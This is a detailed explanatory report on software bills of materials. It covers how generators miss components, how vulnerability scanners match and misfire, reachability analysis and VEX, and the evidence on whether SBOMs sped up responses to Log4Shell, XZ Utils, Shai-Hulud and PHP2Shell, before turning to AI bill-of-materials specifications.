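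A failed search for components can also look like a successful one. When ORT didn't find a lock file it expected, it stopped with an error. Other tools tended to write a valid SBOM with nothing in it. The reason given in a comment in cdxgen's source code is that "Some SBOM is better than no SBOM". That may be true for a developer who knows the tool, but a hospital that checks an empty SBOM for a component with a new flaw will find no match and could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

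### How two tools reached a perfect score

Zhou and colleagues report results that seem to contradict the findings above. They ran Syft and Trivy on lock files from Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects. The two tools produced identical component lists for every project (a Jaccard similarity of 1.0). Both tools also found every correct component, about 270,000 in total.

The correct list in this test was the lock file itself, so the perfect score shows that both tools can copy names and versions from a lock file without losing any. This means that much of the disagreement in earlier studies came from the files that researchers gave the tools. The score doesn't show that the lock file covered everything in the program. If Fernhill ran the test on WardPlan, both tools would list all six packages and score 100%. But the program has seven components, counting the copied date-handling code, so the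 true recall would be 6/7, or 86%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address copied-in dependencies or code that a program loads while running.

They also chose conditions that suited the tools. They removed platform labels from the Ruby packages because Syft and Trivy wrote them differently, and they left out JavaScript because both tools returned empty SBOMs for its most common lock file. Nearly nine in ten of the components in the perfect-score test came from Rust projects, where lock files are routine. Leaving out JavaScript matters because every JavaScript project in Bhuiyan and colleagues' sample had a lock file, yet Trivy found only 26.5% of the components and Syft 40%. Some of Trivy's shortfall may be by design, if it was still leaving out development packages, but a buyer can't assume that a project with a lock file will have a complete SBOM.

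Many projects don't have a lock file to copy. Zhou and colleagues found one in fewer than a third of the 2,414 projects they collected, so they tried to create the missing files automatically.

| Language | Projects without a lock file | Lock file created automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | 552 | 96.4% |
| Ruby | 598 | 76.3% |
| PHP | 303 | 54.5% |
| Python | 220 | 19.1% |

Many of the failures are fixable. The researchers had old versions of PHP and Ruby installed, and for Python they used a single package manager, Poetry, although Python projects use many build systems. A developer who knows the project could pick a suitable tool. Creating a lock file for an old release is harder because the package manager chooses from the dependency versions available today, so the new file may describe a slightly different program from the one customers installed.

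Zhou and colleagues advise suppliers to keep a lock file for every release and make the SBOM from it, and this advice still holds up. It would remove the most avoidable errors, although they also found that scanners working from these lists raised mostly false alarms. Suppliers would still need another way to find copied, linked and downloaded code.

### What the 2026 minimum changes

On July 29, 2026, CISA and its partners raised the number of required data fields from seven to 17. The original seven remain, some with new names or definitions. Three of the ten additions describe a component: its license, its hash, and the algorithm that produced the hash. The other seven describe the SBOM itself: its version, its file format and format version, the generator's name and version, the author's digital signature, and the "generation context", the stage of development at which the author made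 the SBOM.

Several of these would help a recipient interpret the problems that researchers have measured. If two SBOMs for WardPlan differ, the hospital could check whether Fernhill had changed its generator between them. The generation context is less helpful than it might be, because an author need only say "before build", "build" or "after build". "Before build" could describe either a list made from a lock file or one made from a project file with half the components missing.

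The bigger change is in coverage, which should now include all transitive dependencies, not only the top-level ones, so a list of WardPlan's four direct dependencies would no longer qualify. A footnote suggests that an SBOM author may list copied code as if it were a separate version of the original project. The author would have to know about the copied code already, since none of the five generators that Reichmann and colleagues tested could find a copied file.

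CISA also tightened the rule on declared unknowns, so an author who leaves out required information must now state whether it is unknown or deliberately withheld. A recipient may treat an SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential data. Suppose Fernhill can't find out who produced image-decoder and has agreed not to name the company that wrote its calendar component. In 2021 it could have marked both as gaps without saying why. Now the hospital would learn that Fernhill knows who wrote the calendar component, and could ask for the name. The rule works only for gaps that the author notices, so it doesn't help when a generator silently drops a package.

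The new minimum is non-binding guidance, so a supplier can still meet the Cyber Resilience Act with a shorter list.

### Who checks the list

The 2026 document explicitly excludes checks of accuracy, coverage and completeness from the minimum. The new signature can assure a hospital that the SBOM came from Fernhill and that nobody has altered it since, but Fernhill can still sign a list that is wrong. The document also explains a change of wording by saying that data quality has improved so much since 2021 that "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate". The studies published in 2026 don't support that as a general expectation. Zhou and colleagues show that good tools can be accurate with good inputs, but a recipient usually can't see the inputs.

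Many free checking tools test only whether an SBOM follows its format and fills in the required fields. Such a tool would pass a well-formed SBOM for WardPlan that omitted image-decoder. CISA suggests that recipients look for unlisted components by consulting open-source repositories or analyzing the finished program. If the hospital scanned WardPlan and found pdf-writer, which Fernhill had not listed, it could ask Fernhill about that component. If the scan found nothing unlisted, the SBOM could still be incomplete, because the scanner may miss the same components as Fernhill's generator.

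Fernhill can run a better check because it controls the source code. It could plant a harmless component of its own in a test copy of WardPlan, as Reichmann and colleagues did in their tests, once through the package manager, once as a copied file and once as a plugin. It would then know which of the three its generator misses, and could add components of that kind by hand or at least warn customers that the SBOM doesn't cover them.

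## From a component list to a decision to patch

Suppose Fernhill has fixed its generator's blind spots and sends the hospital a complete list of WardPlan's components. The list doesn't show which components are vulnerable, so the hospital also needs a scanner, a program that compares an SBOM with databases of known vulnerabilities. Someone then has to work out which of the scanner's alerts require a patch.

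### How a scanner matches a component to a flaw

The scanner takes one component identifier at a time and looks for database records about that package. For image-decoder, the two entries might look like this:

```
In the SBOM:       pkg:maven/org.example/image-decoder@1.4.2

In the database:   package    pkg:maven/org.example/image-decoder
                   affected   all versions before 1.4.5
                   fixed in   1.4.5
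```

The package names agree and version 1.4.2 is in the affected range, so the scanner raises an alert with the flaw's CVE number.

Even comparing version numbers can produce errors. Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* that software projects number their releases in different ways and that the purl standard treats a version as plain text. In alphabetical order, "1.4.10" comes before "1.4.5". A scanner that sorted versions this way would treat 1.4.10 as the older release and raise an alert for it, even though it already contains the fix.

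The two common identifiers, purl and CPE, both have limits. A generator can build a purl automatically from a package's name and package system, but purls work only for software that a package manager distributes. A CPE can also name hardware or an operating system, but people choose the official CPE names by hand, and a generator has to reproduce them exactly. CISA now asks SBOM authors to list at least one identifier per component, and all of them if there are several, but it concedes that nobody has yet found a universal solution.

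Rosso and colleagues tested seven scanners on 16 small SBOMs with known correct results. All seven could find a vulnerable component from its purl, although two did so only after the researchers filled in a separate version field. When the component had only a CPE, one scanner found the flaw, one warned that it had skipped the component, and five gave neither an alert nor a usable warning. One of those five, FOSSA, displayed the component on screen, so a user could reasonably have assumed that FOSSA had checked it. Some developers updated their scanners after the researchers reported these problems, so the scores are out of date. A hospital can run the same kind of test on its own scanner with an SBOM that lists a component with a known flaw.

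### How names cause misses and false matches

A scanner can miss a flaw in a listed component if the component has been renamed. *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (Rasheed, McPhee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a renamed copy of Log4j, a Java logging library. The original has a critical flaw known as Log4Shell. The SBOM listed the copy under its new name, and none of the four scanners tested raised an alert. The researchers then added a note to the SBOM identifying the original package. Three scanners found the flaw when the SBOM was in SPDX format, but none did when it was in CycloneDX, although both formats have a place for such a note.

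Names can also match when they shouldn't. WardPlan has a component called "calendar", and many unrelated products probably have one too. If Fernhill leaves out the purl and the hospital's scanner searches by name, it may report flaws in other companies' calendar components. A missing version can also cause false alarms. When Rosso and colleagues left the version out of a purl in one test, three of the seven scanners still reported the package's known flaw. This avoids a miss but produces a false alarm whenever the product contains a fixed version. The other four scanners did not report the flaw.

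The choice of generator therefore affects the alerts as well as the list. O'Donoghue, Boles and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) Generation on Vulnerability Detection*, used both Syft and Trivy to make SBOMs for the same 1,303 Docker images, which are applications packaged with the software they need to run. The scanner Grype reported the same number of vulnerabilities from both SBOMs for only 2% of the images. On average, it reported over 440 more from the Syft SBOMs; Syft and Grype come from the same company. Trivy can also scan SBOMs, and its two counts matched for 7% to 12% of images, depending on the SBOM format. The study used 2024 versions of the tools. It compared only the number of alerts, so it can't show which count was closer to the truth.

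### Gaps in the vulnerability databases

Even with a perfect SBOM, a perfect scanner still depends on its vulnerability database. Many scanners draw on the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), whose staff have traditionally added details to each CVE, such as a severity score and the CPE names of affected products. Without those names, a scanner that matches by CPE may be unable to link the CVE to a component in the SBOM.

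The NVD's staff fell behind in early 2024. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the database, announced in April 2026 that it had been unable to clear the backlog, partly because submissions kept increasing. It moved backlogged CVEs published before March 1, 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, NIST now prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and flaws in critical software or software the federal government uses. A flaw in an obscure image library may meet none of these criteria. It would still have a CVE number, but a scanner that relied on the NVD's product names could miss it.

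Other databases, including GitHub's advisories and Google's Open Source Vulnerabilities database, fill some of these gaps, and many scanners use several. But the number of CVE disclosures keeps growing, and the 2026 total had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). To catch up, NIST asked in August for public comments on modernizing the NVD (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*), and CISA set out a framework for better CVE data in September (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*).

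With all these ways to miss a flaw, a scan with no alerts doesn't show that a product is safe, even when the SBOM is complete.

### How many alerts matter

After testing lock files, Zhou and colleagues tested what scanners do with an accurate SBOM. They ran Grype and Trivy on SBOMs made from lock files from Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects. Grype reported 5,615 vulnerabilities in 496 projects, and Trivy reported almost as many. The two scanners agreed almost perfectly, which suggests that much of the disagreement in the 2024 study came from the SBOMs.

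The researchers couldn't check thousands of alerts by hand, so they chose 16 projects, four in each language. In each language, three projects had close to the typical number of alerts, and the fourth was picked at random. If an advisory named the vulnerable functions, the researchers searched the project for calls to them. Otherwise, they read the code. They confirmed nine of the 113 alerts, and 12 of the 16 projects had no confirmed vulnerability.

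Zhou and colleagues call the result a 92% false positive rate. The name is slightly misleading, because a false positive rate normally measures how often a test raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. Their figure is the share of alerts that they did not confirm:

```
(113 − 9) / 113 = 92.0%
```

The figure doesn't measure how many real flaws the scanners missed. It also comes from a small sample of open-source projects, and one of them, the music library manager beets, supplied four of the nine confirmed alerts. An earlier version of the paper, which checked only one project per language, reported 97.5%. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overlooked some real vulnerabilities. The percentage could easily be different for commercial products such as WardPlan, but it would have to be very different to change the conclusion that most alerts don't need an urgent response.

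*VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) found a higher share of real problems than the 8% that Zhou and colleagues found. Five people with security experience examined 75 cases in which a popular open-source project depended on a component with a known flaw, and judged that the project was affected in 29% of them. The difference probably reflects how the researchers chose their cases. Shi and colleagues started from code changes in which developers had mentioned a CVE and edited their list of dependencies, so someone had already thought the flaw worth attention. Neither figure is a good estimate for software in general, but most of the alerts in both samples were false alarms.

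The experts in Shi and colleagues' study spent about 30 minutes on each case. At that pace, one person would need about 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work, to check Grype's 5,615 alerts. A developer may find it quicker to update every flagged component without checking whether the flaw matters, but the hospital can't do that with WardPlan.

### What reachability analysis can show

Most false alarms happen because a scanner matches whole packages, while a flaw is usually in one or a few functions. Suppose a researcher finds a second flaw in image-decoder, in a function that reads animated pictures. The scanner will flag WardPlan again. But if pdf-writer uses image-decoder only to read still photographs, WardPlan never runs the faulty function.

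Reachability analysis looks for such cases. A tool builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. It starts from the points where the program begins or receives input, and follows the calls from WardPlan's own code through report-builder and pdf-writer to image-decoder. If no path leads to the faulty function, the tool marks the flaw as unreachable.

When Zhou and colleagues applied a function-call check to their 113 alerts, 42 remained, including all nine that they had confirmed. That is a reduction of 62.8%. They report 61.9%, so their figure may be off by one alert. Of the 42 remaining alerts, 33 were still unconfirmed, so nearly four in five were probably false.

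The method works better when the vulnerability database names the faulty functions in machine-readable form, as the Go language's database does. Zhou and colleagues wrote a tool that checked whether those functions were present in the finished programs of 12 Go projects, and the number of alerts fell by 74%, from 121 to 31. They did not check by hand that every discarded alert was false. For the other languages, advisories usually describe the faulty functions in ordinary prose, if at all. Developers of major SBOM tools told the researchers that this was a known bottleneck that nobody had solved at scale.

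An "unreachable" result depends on the accuracy of the call graph. Rasheed and colleagues explain that tools trace direct calls well but have trouble with calls whose target is set only while the program is running. For instance, WardPlan might read a function's name from a settings file and then call it, a technique known as reflection. The call graph may omit that call, so the tool could wrongly report a dangerous flaw as unreachable. The result also applies to only one version of the program. Fernhill's next release, or a plugin that the hospital installs later, could call code that WardPlan itself never used.

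A reachable flaw isn't necessarily exploitable either. Among Shi and colleagues' 75 cases, 38 were safe because the project couldn't reach the faulty code, and another 15 were safe for other reasons, such as a configuration that blocked the attack or an attack that needed an environment in which the project did not run. A call graph alone would not show these reasons, so someone has to know how the product works and how customers set it up.

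### VEX and who does the checking

The hospital can't easily check reachability itself, because it doesn't have WardPlan's source code. VEX lets Fernhill do the analysis once and send every customer the answer. A VEX statement names a product, a vulnerability and one of four statuses:

| Status | What Fernhill would mean by it |
|---|---|
| Not affected | WardPlan contains the component, but attackers can't exploit the flaw there |
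| Affected | Attackers may be able to exploit the flaw in WardPlan |
| Fixed | This version of WardPlan contains a fix |
| Under investigation | Fernhill doesn't know yet |

When Fernhill marks a product "not affected", it can add a reason, such as that the product never runs the vulnerable code. A scanner can then hide the alert. Suppliers are best placed to write these statements, but a customer's security team can also write them for its own use.

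Few suppliers seem to write VEX statements. No study appears to have counted how many do, so the best evidence is indirect. Participants in a July 2025 meeting on government software supply chains said VEX adoption remained low and companies didn't produce statements unless told to, according to *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026). Rosso and colleagues found no real-world SBOM with VEX data embedded in the CycloneDX format, though Cisco does publish VEX statements. Suppliers also face little legal pressure. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require VEX, according to *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description*.

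Zhou and colleagues object that VEX is only a format for passing on a conclusion. Somebody still has to do the analysis, and VEX moves that work from the customer to the supplier but provides no check on the result. The supplier may also prefer to answer "not affected" because that costs less than producing a patch. Participants in the 2025 meeting traced VEX back to a large supplier that wanted to cut its customer support costs and point out vulnerabilities it did not intend to address.

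The reply is that suppliers know their products best. If Fernhill has 200 hospital customers and each would spend half an hour checking an alert, one analysis by Fernhill replaces 100 hours of work by people who know less about the product. CISA makes a similar case but adds that the statement must come from a trusted source.

Both arguments are right but incomplete. Moving the work to the supplier is an advantage of VEX if the supplier does it properly, but a hospital can't tell from the status alone whether Fernhill did. A specific reason, such as "WardPlan never opens animated pictures", helps because a security tester could try to disprove it, and Fernhill would be embarrassed if it turned out to be false.

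Automation may make the analysis cheaper, but the results so far are mixed. *Vexed by VEX tools* (2025), by Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid, compared tools that generate VEX reports for packaged applications and found low consistency, according to a summary by Rasheed and colleagues. Shi and colleagues gave their 75 cases to AI agents that could read the code and search the web. Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 60 cents per case and caught 88% of the affected cases, but about a quarter of its "affected" verdicts were wrong. GPT-5.5 raised fewer false alarms but missed 27% of the affected cases. Newer models may do better. At these error rates, an agent could help an analyst decide what to examine first, but a supplier shouldn't publish the agent's "not affected" verdicts unchecked.

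Even a correct VEX statement can mislead if a scanner applies it too widely. Suppose pdf-writer's developers correctly state that the flaw in animated pictures does not affect pdf-writer. If WardPlan's own code also calls image-decoder to show animated pictures, WardPlan is still exposed, because the statement covers only pdf-writer. Rasheed and colleagues built four test programs around a library with a statement of this kind. Three of the four could reach the vulnerable code by another route. Trivy hid the alert for all four programs. Grype and CVE-Bin-Tool ignored the statement and kept all four alerts, including a false one for the program that could not reach the vulnerable code. Trivy's mistake is more dangerous for a hospital, because staff would never see the alerts for programs that are exposed.

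Better lists would not fix most of these problems. Zhou and colleagues started with accurate component lists and still got mostly false alarms, because the vulnerability records rarely identified the faulty functions in a usable form. If a researcher describes a flaw in a blog post but no database records it, even a complete SBOM will produce no alert. A list helps only if warnings exist in a form that can be matched to it. For Java packages, a warning needs at least a standard package name and a range of affected versions, and an AIBOM will need some equivalent for flaws in models.

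## Whether SBOMs have made vulnerability response faster

Better lists and warnings are worth having only if they make organizations safer. Three outcomes would show whether they do: how long an organization takes to find its affected systems, how long it takes to patch them, and how many break-ins it avoids.

Most of the evidence on whether SBOMs have made vulnerability response faster consists of single cases and testimony (practitioners' opinions of what SBOMs achieve), much of it from companies that sell security tools. The strongest evidence would be a controlled comparison, in which researchers give SBOMs to some organizations but not to similar ones, and time how quickly both respond. A limited search found no such comparison, though one may exist. Observational data are weaker, because well-run organizations may be more likely to use SBOMs. Single cases are weaker still, and testimony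 is the weakest.

*Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025) examined open-source projects that had published SBOMs and found that they left high-severity flaws in their dependencies unpatched for several months. This observational study had no comparison group, so projects without SBOMs may be even slower, and some of the flaws may have been unreachable. But the result shows that publishing an SBOM doesn't guarantee quick patching.

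### The hospital's inventory and the supplier's SBOM

Much of the confusion about outcomes comes from using the name "SBOM" for two different records. A supplier's SBOM can show the hospital that WardPlan contains image-decoder. The hospital's internal inventory, which lists its machines and the software on them, can show that WardPlan runs on three servers, including one in a clinic the hospital took over last year. The hospital needs both facts to patch every affected server.

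Fernhill may also have made an SBOM for its own use. If that SBOM helps Fernhill release a patch a week sooner, every customer benefits, but this wouldn't show that sending SBOMs to customers makes any difference.

Synopsys, which sold the Black Duck scanning tools at the time, drew the same distinction in its advice on Log4Shell. Its users already had component data for the software they developed themselves, but organizations were not yet exchanging SBOMs with each other. Synopsys expected that exchange to replace "calling every single supplier" with a database search.

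### Log4Shell

The Log4Shell flaw in Log4j became public on December 9, 2021. Nobody had a list of Log4j's users, because it was free to download and developers had built it into thousands of other packages. The fullest account of the search for them is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The Board, which the US government had set up to investigate major cyber incidents, gathered evidence from nearly 80 organizations and individuals.

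The Board spoke with groups representing organizations that used SBOMs. None reported using them to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. The Board blamed inconsistent field descriptions, missing version information, and a lack of automation for the people receiving SBOMs.

Organizations searched in other ways. They ran scanners, although common scanning methods had trouble finding a library buried inside other components, and they waited for suppliers to report which products were affected. Four days after the disclosure, CISA opened a public list of vulnerable products, which gave a hospital some of the information that SBOMs from its suppliers would have provided. Israel's national cyber agency combined scans with a database of system configurations and data from internet providers. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours, roughly 16 people working for a year, on its entire response, including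 the search.

According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the organizations that responded most effectively to the Log4j vulnerability already understood where they used the software. This is the best evidence that an internal inventory helps. But the same organizations also had technical resources and mature processes for assessing risks and mobilizing staff, and the Board did not try to separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of knowing where Log4j was used.

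Log4Shell was also an early test for SBOMs received from suppliers. The US government had published its minimum elements for an SBOM only five months before, and few suppliers were sending SBOMs. The Board's finding that SBOMs did not help in 2021 therefore doesn't show that they can't. The Board called them promising and recommended that developers ship them with their software.

Even a perfect set of SBOMs would have left much of the work undone. Researchers kept finding flaws in Log4j, so organizations had to upgrade more than once, and many had to wait for their suppliers' patches. While they waited, some security teams deleted the vulnerable file, filtered network traffic or disconnected machines. A good inventory would have let them take these steps sooner and saved staff from searching for Log4j again before each upgrade.

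The Board learned of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure, and attackers exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted. But nobody can say how many break-ins faster searches prevented, because many organizations did not collect or report the data on exploitation needed to reliably compare those that searched quickly with those that didn't.

### Packages that attackers have altered

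Log4Shell was an accidental flaw. In other cases, an attacker puts harmful code into a trusted package, and an SBOM compiled before anyone notices will list the package with no sign of a problem.

XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems, is the clearest example. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to the project and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024, this person released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 with a hidden backdoor that could give an attacker control of some Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in March because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long.

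An SBOM written the day before Freund's announcement could have been correct in every field. The name and version would have been right, and the hash would have matched the official release, because the attacker had altered the official release itself.

SBOMs became useful once the announcement named the two bad versions, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, because an administrator with an up-to-date SBOM for every server could search for them. An administrator without SBOMs could also find them by running a command on each machine to check its version. SBOMs would have helped more with sealed appliances, where the customer can't run such a command. But the backdoor had mostly reached test and development versions of Linux, so the event provides little evidence of how much time SBOMs save.

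The Shai-Hulud worm spread faster. In September 2025 it infected more than 500 packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for passwords and access keys. If it found a key for publishing to npm, it used the key to release infected versions of the developer's other packages. A second wave followed in November.

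An SBOM cannot undo damage done before a warning comes out. Suppose a Fernhill developer installed an infected package on a Monday morning and the warning came out that afternoon. An SBOM could help Fernhill find the package, but the worm would already have stolen the developer's keys. Fernhill would have to replace all the keys as well as update the package.

The SBOM for WardPlan might not list the package, because the worm could do its damage on a developer's laptop or a build server, through a testing tool that Fernhill never ships to customers. A list of what the hospital receives can reasonably leave out such tools, but Fernhill needs a separate record of what its developers install.

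If npm removes an infected version and Fernhill's next build picks a clean one, the infected version will appear in an SBOM saved on the day of the infection but not in the latest one. Anchore, the company behind the generator Syft and the scanner Grype, recommends keeping old SBOMs for this purpose and points out that they take up far less space than copies of the software. A saved lock file could often provide the same evidence.

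### The PHP emergency

The events of October 2026 tested how much vulnerability response had improved in the five years since Log4Shell. On October 21, the developers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws known together as PHP2Shell. The flaws let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17 and reports mass activity shortly after the patches came out. Even an instant search for affected software on October 21 would have come too late to stop the earliest attackers.

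According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), many operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fixed package, and how to tell whether the update had worked. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

*We Thought We Had No PHP. We Were Wrong* (cl0qsearch, 2026) describes how a small search engine company looked for PHP on its own systems. The company's software is mostly written in Go, and its public website showed no sign of PHP. When staff checked the machines, they found PHP active on two of them, including the one that hosted the database. An SBOM for the search engine would probably not have listed PHP, which was installed on the servers but was not part of the product. The company needed an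 inventory of its machines, and it had to compile one during the emergency.

Security tools offered quick substitutes. ZAP (2026), a free web security scanner, added a check for the PHP version that many servers announce in their responses. This wouldn't have worked for the search engine company, whose site didn't reveal its PHP version. Velociraptor's *Generic.Applications.PHPInventory* looks for PHP on the machines themselves, and its documentation warns that "an unknown version is not a negative result".

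Version numbers also caused trouble. The PHP project no longer fixes version 8.1, but Ubuntu, a widely used Linux distribution, released its own patched package for it. Ubuntu also patched PHP 8.3 without adopting the project's new version number. A hospital that compared its inventory with the project's list of fixed versions could therefore have mistaken a patched server for a vulnerable one.

PHP also runs inside equipment that customers can't inspect, where supplier SBOMs should help most. The security analyst Sanabria listed old routers, network storage and Cisco appliances among the products that use PHP, though he considered them low risk if outsiders couldn't reach them. A hospital with an SBOM for each of its appliances could have searched for PHP within minutes of the announcement.

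Customers seem to have relied on asking their suppliers. *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Cisco, Fortinet and other suppliers checking their products and publishing advisories. Finite State sells tools for producing and analyzing SBOMs, yet several of its customers asked whether it was affected, according to its security chief in *Finite State Statement on PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Hagi, 2026). In *PHP Vulnerabilities Exposed* (Mallis, 2026), an Australian IT provider said vendors were withholding details of which of their systems were affected because this information would help attackers.

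The feared wave of break-ins did not come, at least in the first days. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, attributes this to the months of private work that got fixes to the largest web hosts before the announcement, and to the flaws being hard to exploit. Sanabria had not yet seen evidence of any breaches, and also thought defenders had been lucky. None of these accounts credits SBOMs with a faster response. This is weak evidence against SBOMs, since an organization that searched its SBOMs and finished in ten minutes would have little reason to write about it. But if SBOMs had made much difference, a clear success should have been easy to find five years after the executive order.

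### From weeks to minutes

Supporters often claim that SBOMs cut the search for a vulnerable component from weeks or months to hours or minutes. The claim also appears in the research literature. *A Risk Estimation Study of Native Code Vulnerabilities in Android Applications* (2024) says that industries using SBOMs identified Log4Shell rapidly and responded more effectively. It relies on an earlier review of 200 internet articles about SBOMs, which put the difference at a few hours versus weeks. This apparent research finding may therefore come from blog posts.

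It is also hard to reconcile with what the Cyber Safety Review Board heard. The fast organizations may have had component lists for their own software and called them SBOMs, while the Board was asking about something broader. Or they may not have been among those the Board consulted. The published accounts don't show which explanation, if either, is correct.

Anchore claims in its marketing that SBOMs speed up vulnerability response, telling customers that "minutes, not months, decide outcomes". Practitioners say similar things. One interviewed for *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials* (Xia et al., 2023) said that customers would "immediately know" whether a flaw affected them, "if the SBOM is accurate". That describes how SBOMs should work, and accuracy is a demanding condition because SBOM generators miss many components.

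One vendor's case suggests that tools other than SBOMs can also save a lot of time. Balbix (2022), which sells software for tracking a company's machines, described a Fortune 100 customer that had no SBOMs for most of its applications. The customer estimated that finding Log4j would take two to three months. With Balbix's product, it expected to find and fix every identified copy within about six weeks of the disclosure. The true saving is uncertain because the first figure was a forecast made in a crisis and the second was reported by the seller. If Balbix sold SBOMs, however, people might cite the same case as proof that SBOMs work.

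The claim that SBOMs cut vulnerability response from weeks to minutes is partly true. A computer can search thousands of SBOMs in minutes, far faster than any team could inspect the products themselves. But the minutes cover only the search, while the weeks include contacting suppliers, finding forgotten machines and checking the results. A fair comparison would also count the time spent collecting SBOMs beforehand and dealing with false alarms afterward.

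Confounding is a bigger problem. Well-run organizations are more likely to keep SBOMs, and they would respond quickly anyway. Suppose there are 100 hospitals. Forty are well run and find affected systems in 2 days, and the other 60 take 20 days. SBOMs make no difference to either group, but 30 of the well-run hospitals have them, compared with 6 of the others. The averages would be:

```
With SBOMs:      (30 × 2 + 6 × 20) / 36   =  5.0 days
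Without SBOMs:   (10 × 2 + 54 × 20) / 64  = 17.2 days
```

A survey of these hospitals would find that SBOM users responded more than three times as fast as non-users, even though the SBOMs had no effect. Any simple comparison of users and non-users has this weakness, however many organizations it includes.

Finding the component is also only part of the delay. According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, a 2024 Sonatype report found that fixing even critical flaws took 200 to 250 days on average. Eliminating a three-week search would shorten a 225-day delay by only 9%. Those three weeks could still matter more than the rest, because attacks on a famous flaw can start within hours, and a hospital that knows where it is exposed can switch off a feature while it waits for the patch.

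### A study that could settle it

Researchers could answer the question with a drill, without waiting for the next emergency. They might recruit 200 hospitals that use many of the same products, group them by size and by how quickly they patched in the past, and then randomly divide each group four ways:

| Internal inventory | SBOMs from suppliers |
|---|---|
| As it is now | None |
| As it is now | For every participating product |
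| Improved at the researchers' expense | None |
| Improved at the researchers' expense | For every participating product |

The suppliers would have to send the SBOMs they normally produce, mistakes included, because a study that used perfect lists would not show how well ordinary ones work. Before the drill, the researchers would examine the products and the hospitals' machines to find out which contained a particular component.

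Some months later, they would announce an imaginary flaw in that component and ask each hospital for a list of affected machines. They would record how long each hospital took, what share of the affected machines it found, and how many machines it listed by mistake. A day into the drill, each supplier would send every hospital an advisory, as it would in a real emergency, to test whether SBOMs improve on what hospitals already have. To measure patching as well, the suppliers could release a harmless update and record when each hospital installed it.

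Comparing the four groups would show whether supplier SBOMs help on their own or only when a hospital also has a good inventory. If a better inventory alone produced most of the gain, hospitals should pay for that first. Repeating the drill with a component that had been copied into a product by hand would show how often an incomplete SBOM leads hospitals to conclude wrongly that a product is unaffected.

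Researchers couldn't use a drill to test whether SBOMs prevent break-ins, and would find it hard to test even with a larger trial. If a flaw led to break-ins at 1% of organizations without SBOMs and 0.5% of those with them, researchers would need about 4,700 organizations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Every victim would also have to notice and report the break-in.

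## What AI bills of materials ask for and how much gets filled in

AIBOMs are too new for anyone to know whether they speed up the response to a flaw. Researchers have instead measured how much of an AIBOM they can fill in today. The amount depends on which fields the specifications include and on what a model's developers have documented and published.

The main specifications all treat an AI system as software with extra parts. WardPlan 5's AIBOM would still list image-decoder and the other ordinary components, along with the assistant's model and its training data.

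### SPDX's AI and dataset profiles

SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, divides its fields into profiles, each for one kind of information. The AI profile describes a model, including its type, training settings, test results, known limitations and energy use. The dataset profile describes where the data came from, how its creators collected and cleaned it, what biases it has, and whether it includes sensitive personal information.

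*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) describes how a working group open to anyone chose these fields. Over 82 meetings, its 92 participants considered 103 candidates, many from existing documents such as model cards, and kept 36. They wanted a list short enough for real projects to fill in, even if the description was incomplete. They postponed fields for a model's configuration and deployment until version 3.1 because that information was hard to capture.

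Only five of the 20 fields in the AI profile are required, and six of the 18 in the dataset profile. (The two profiles add up to 38 fields, not 36, perhaps because they share some.) All five required fields for a model come from the parts of SPDX that describe ordinary software, as do five of the six for a dataset. ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* lists the model's type, limitations and energy use as optional. A supplier could therefore write a valid entry for a model without saying how it was trained or where it fails.

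Rajbahadur and colleagues also checked whether the profiles can hold the information people need. They found a place for 13 of the 14 kinds of information that two articles of the EU's AI Act require, and for all 46 requirements drawn from eight studies. But people who had helped design the profiles did much of this matching. Some of the matches with medical device rules also relied on general text fields, which programs can't easily compare.

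A field is useful only if somebody has the information to fill it in. In a 2024 trial at a multinational software company, web scraping and services such as Hugging Face's supplied the information for 40% of the fields for models that other organizations had made. A machine learning engineer at a startup told Rajbahadur and colleagues that the company usually put off writing documentation and regretted it later.

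Even a completed field may not help much. The SPDX AI Working Group's minimal example, for a program that classifies the sentiment of a text, records an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.4669192. The example doesn't name the test data, so a reader can't tell how hard the test was or whether the score is good.

The profiles are still changing. According to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), the first draft of SPDX 3.1, from January 2026, updates both profiles, and AI agent security is planned for the next draft.

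### CycloneDX and an entry for one model

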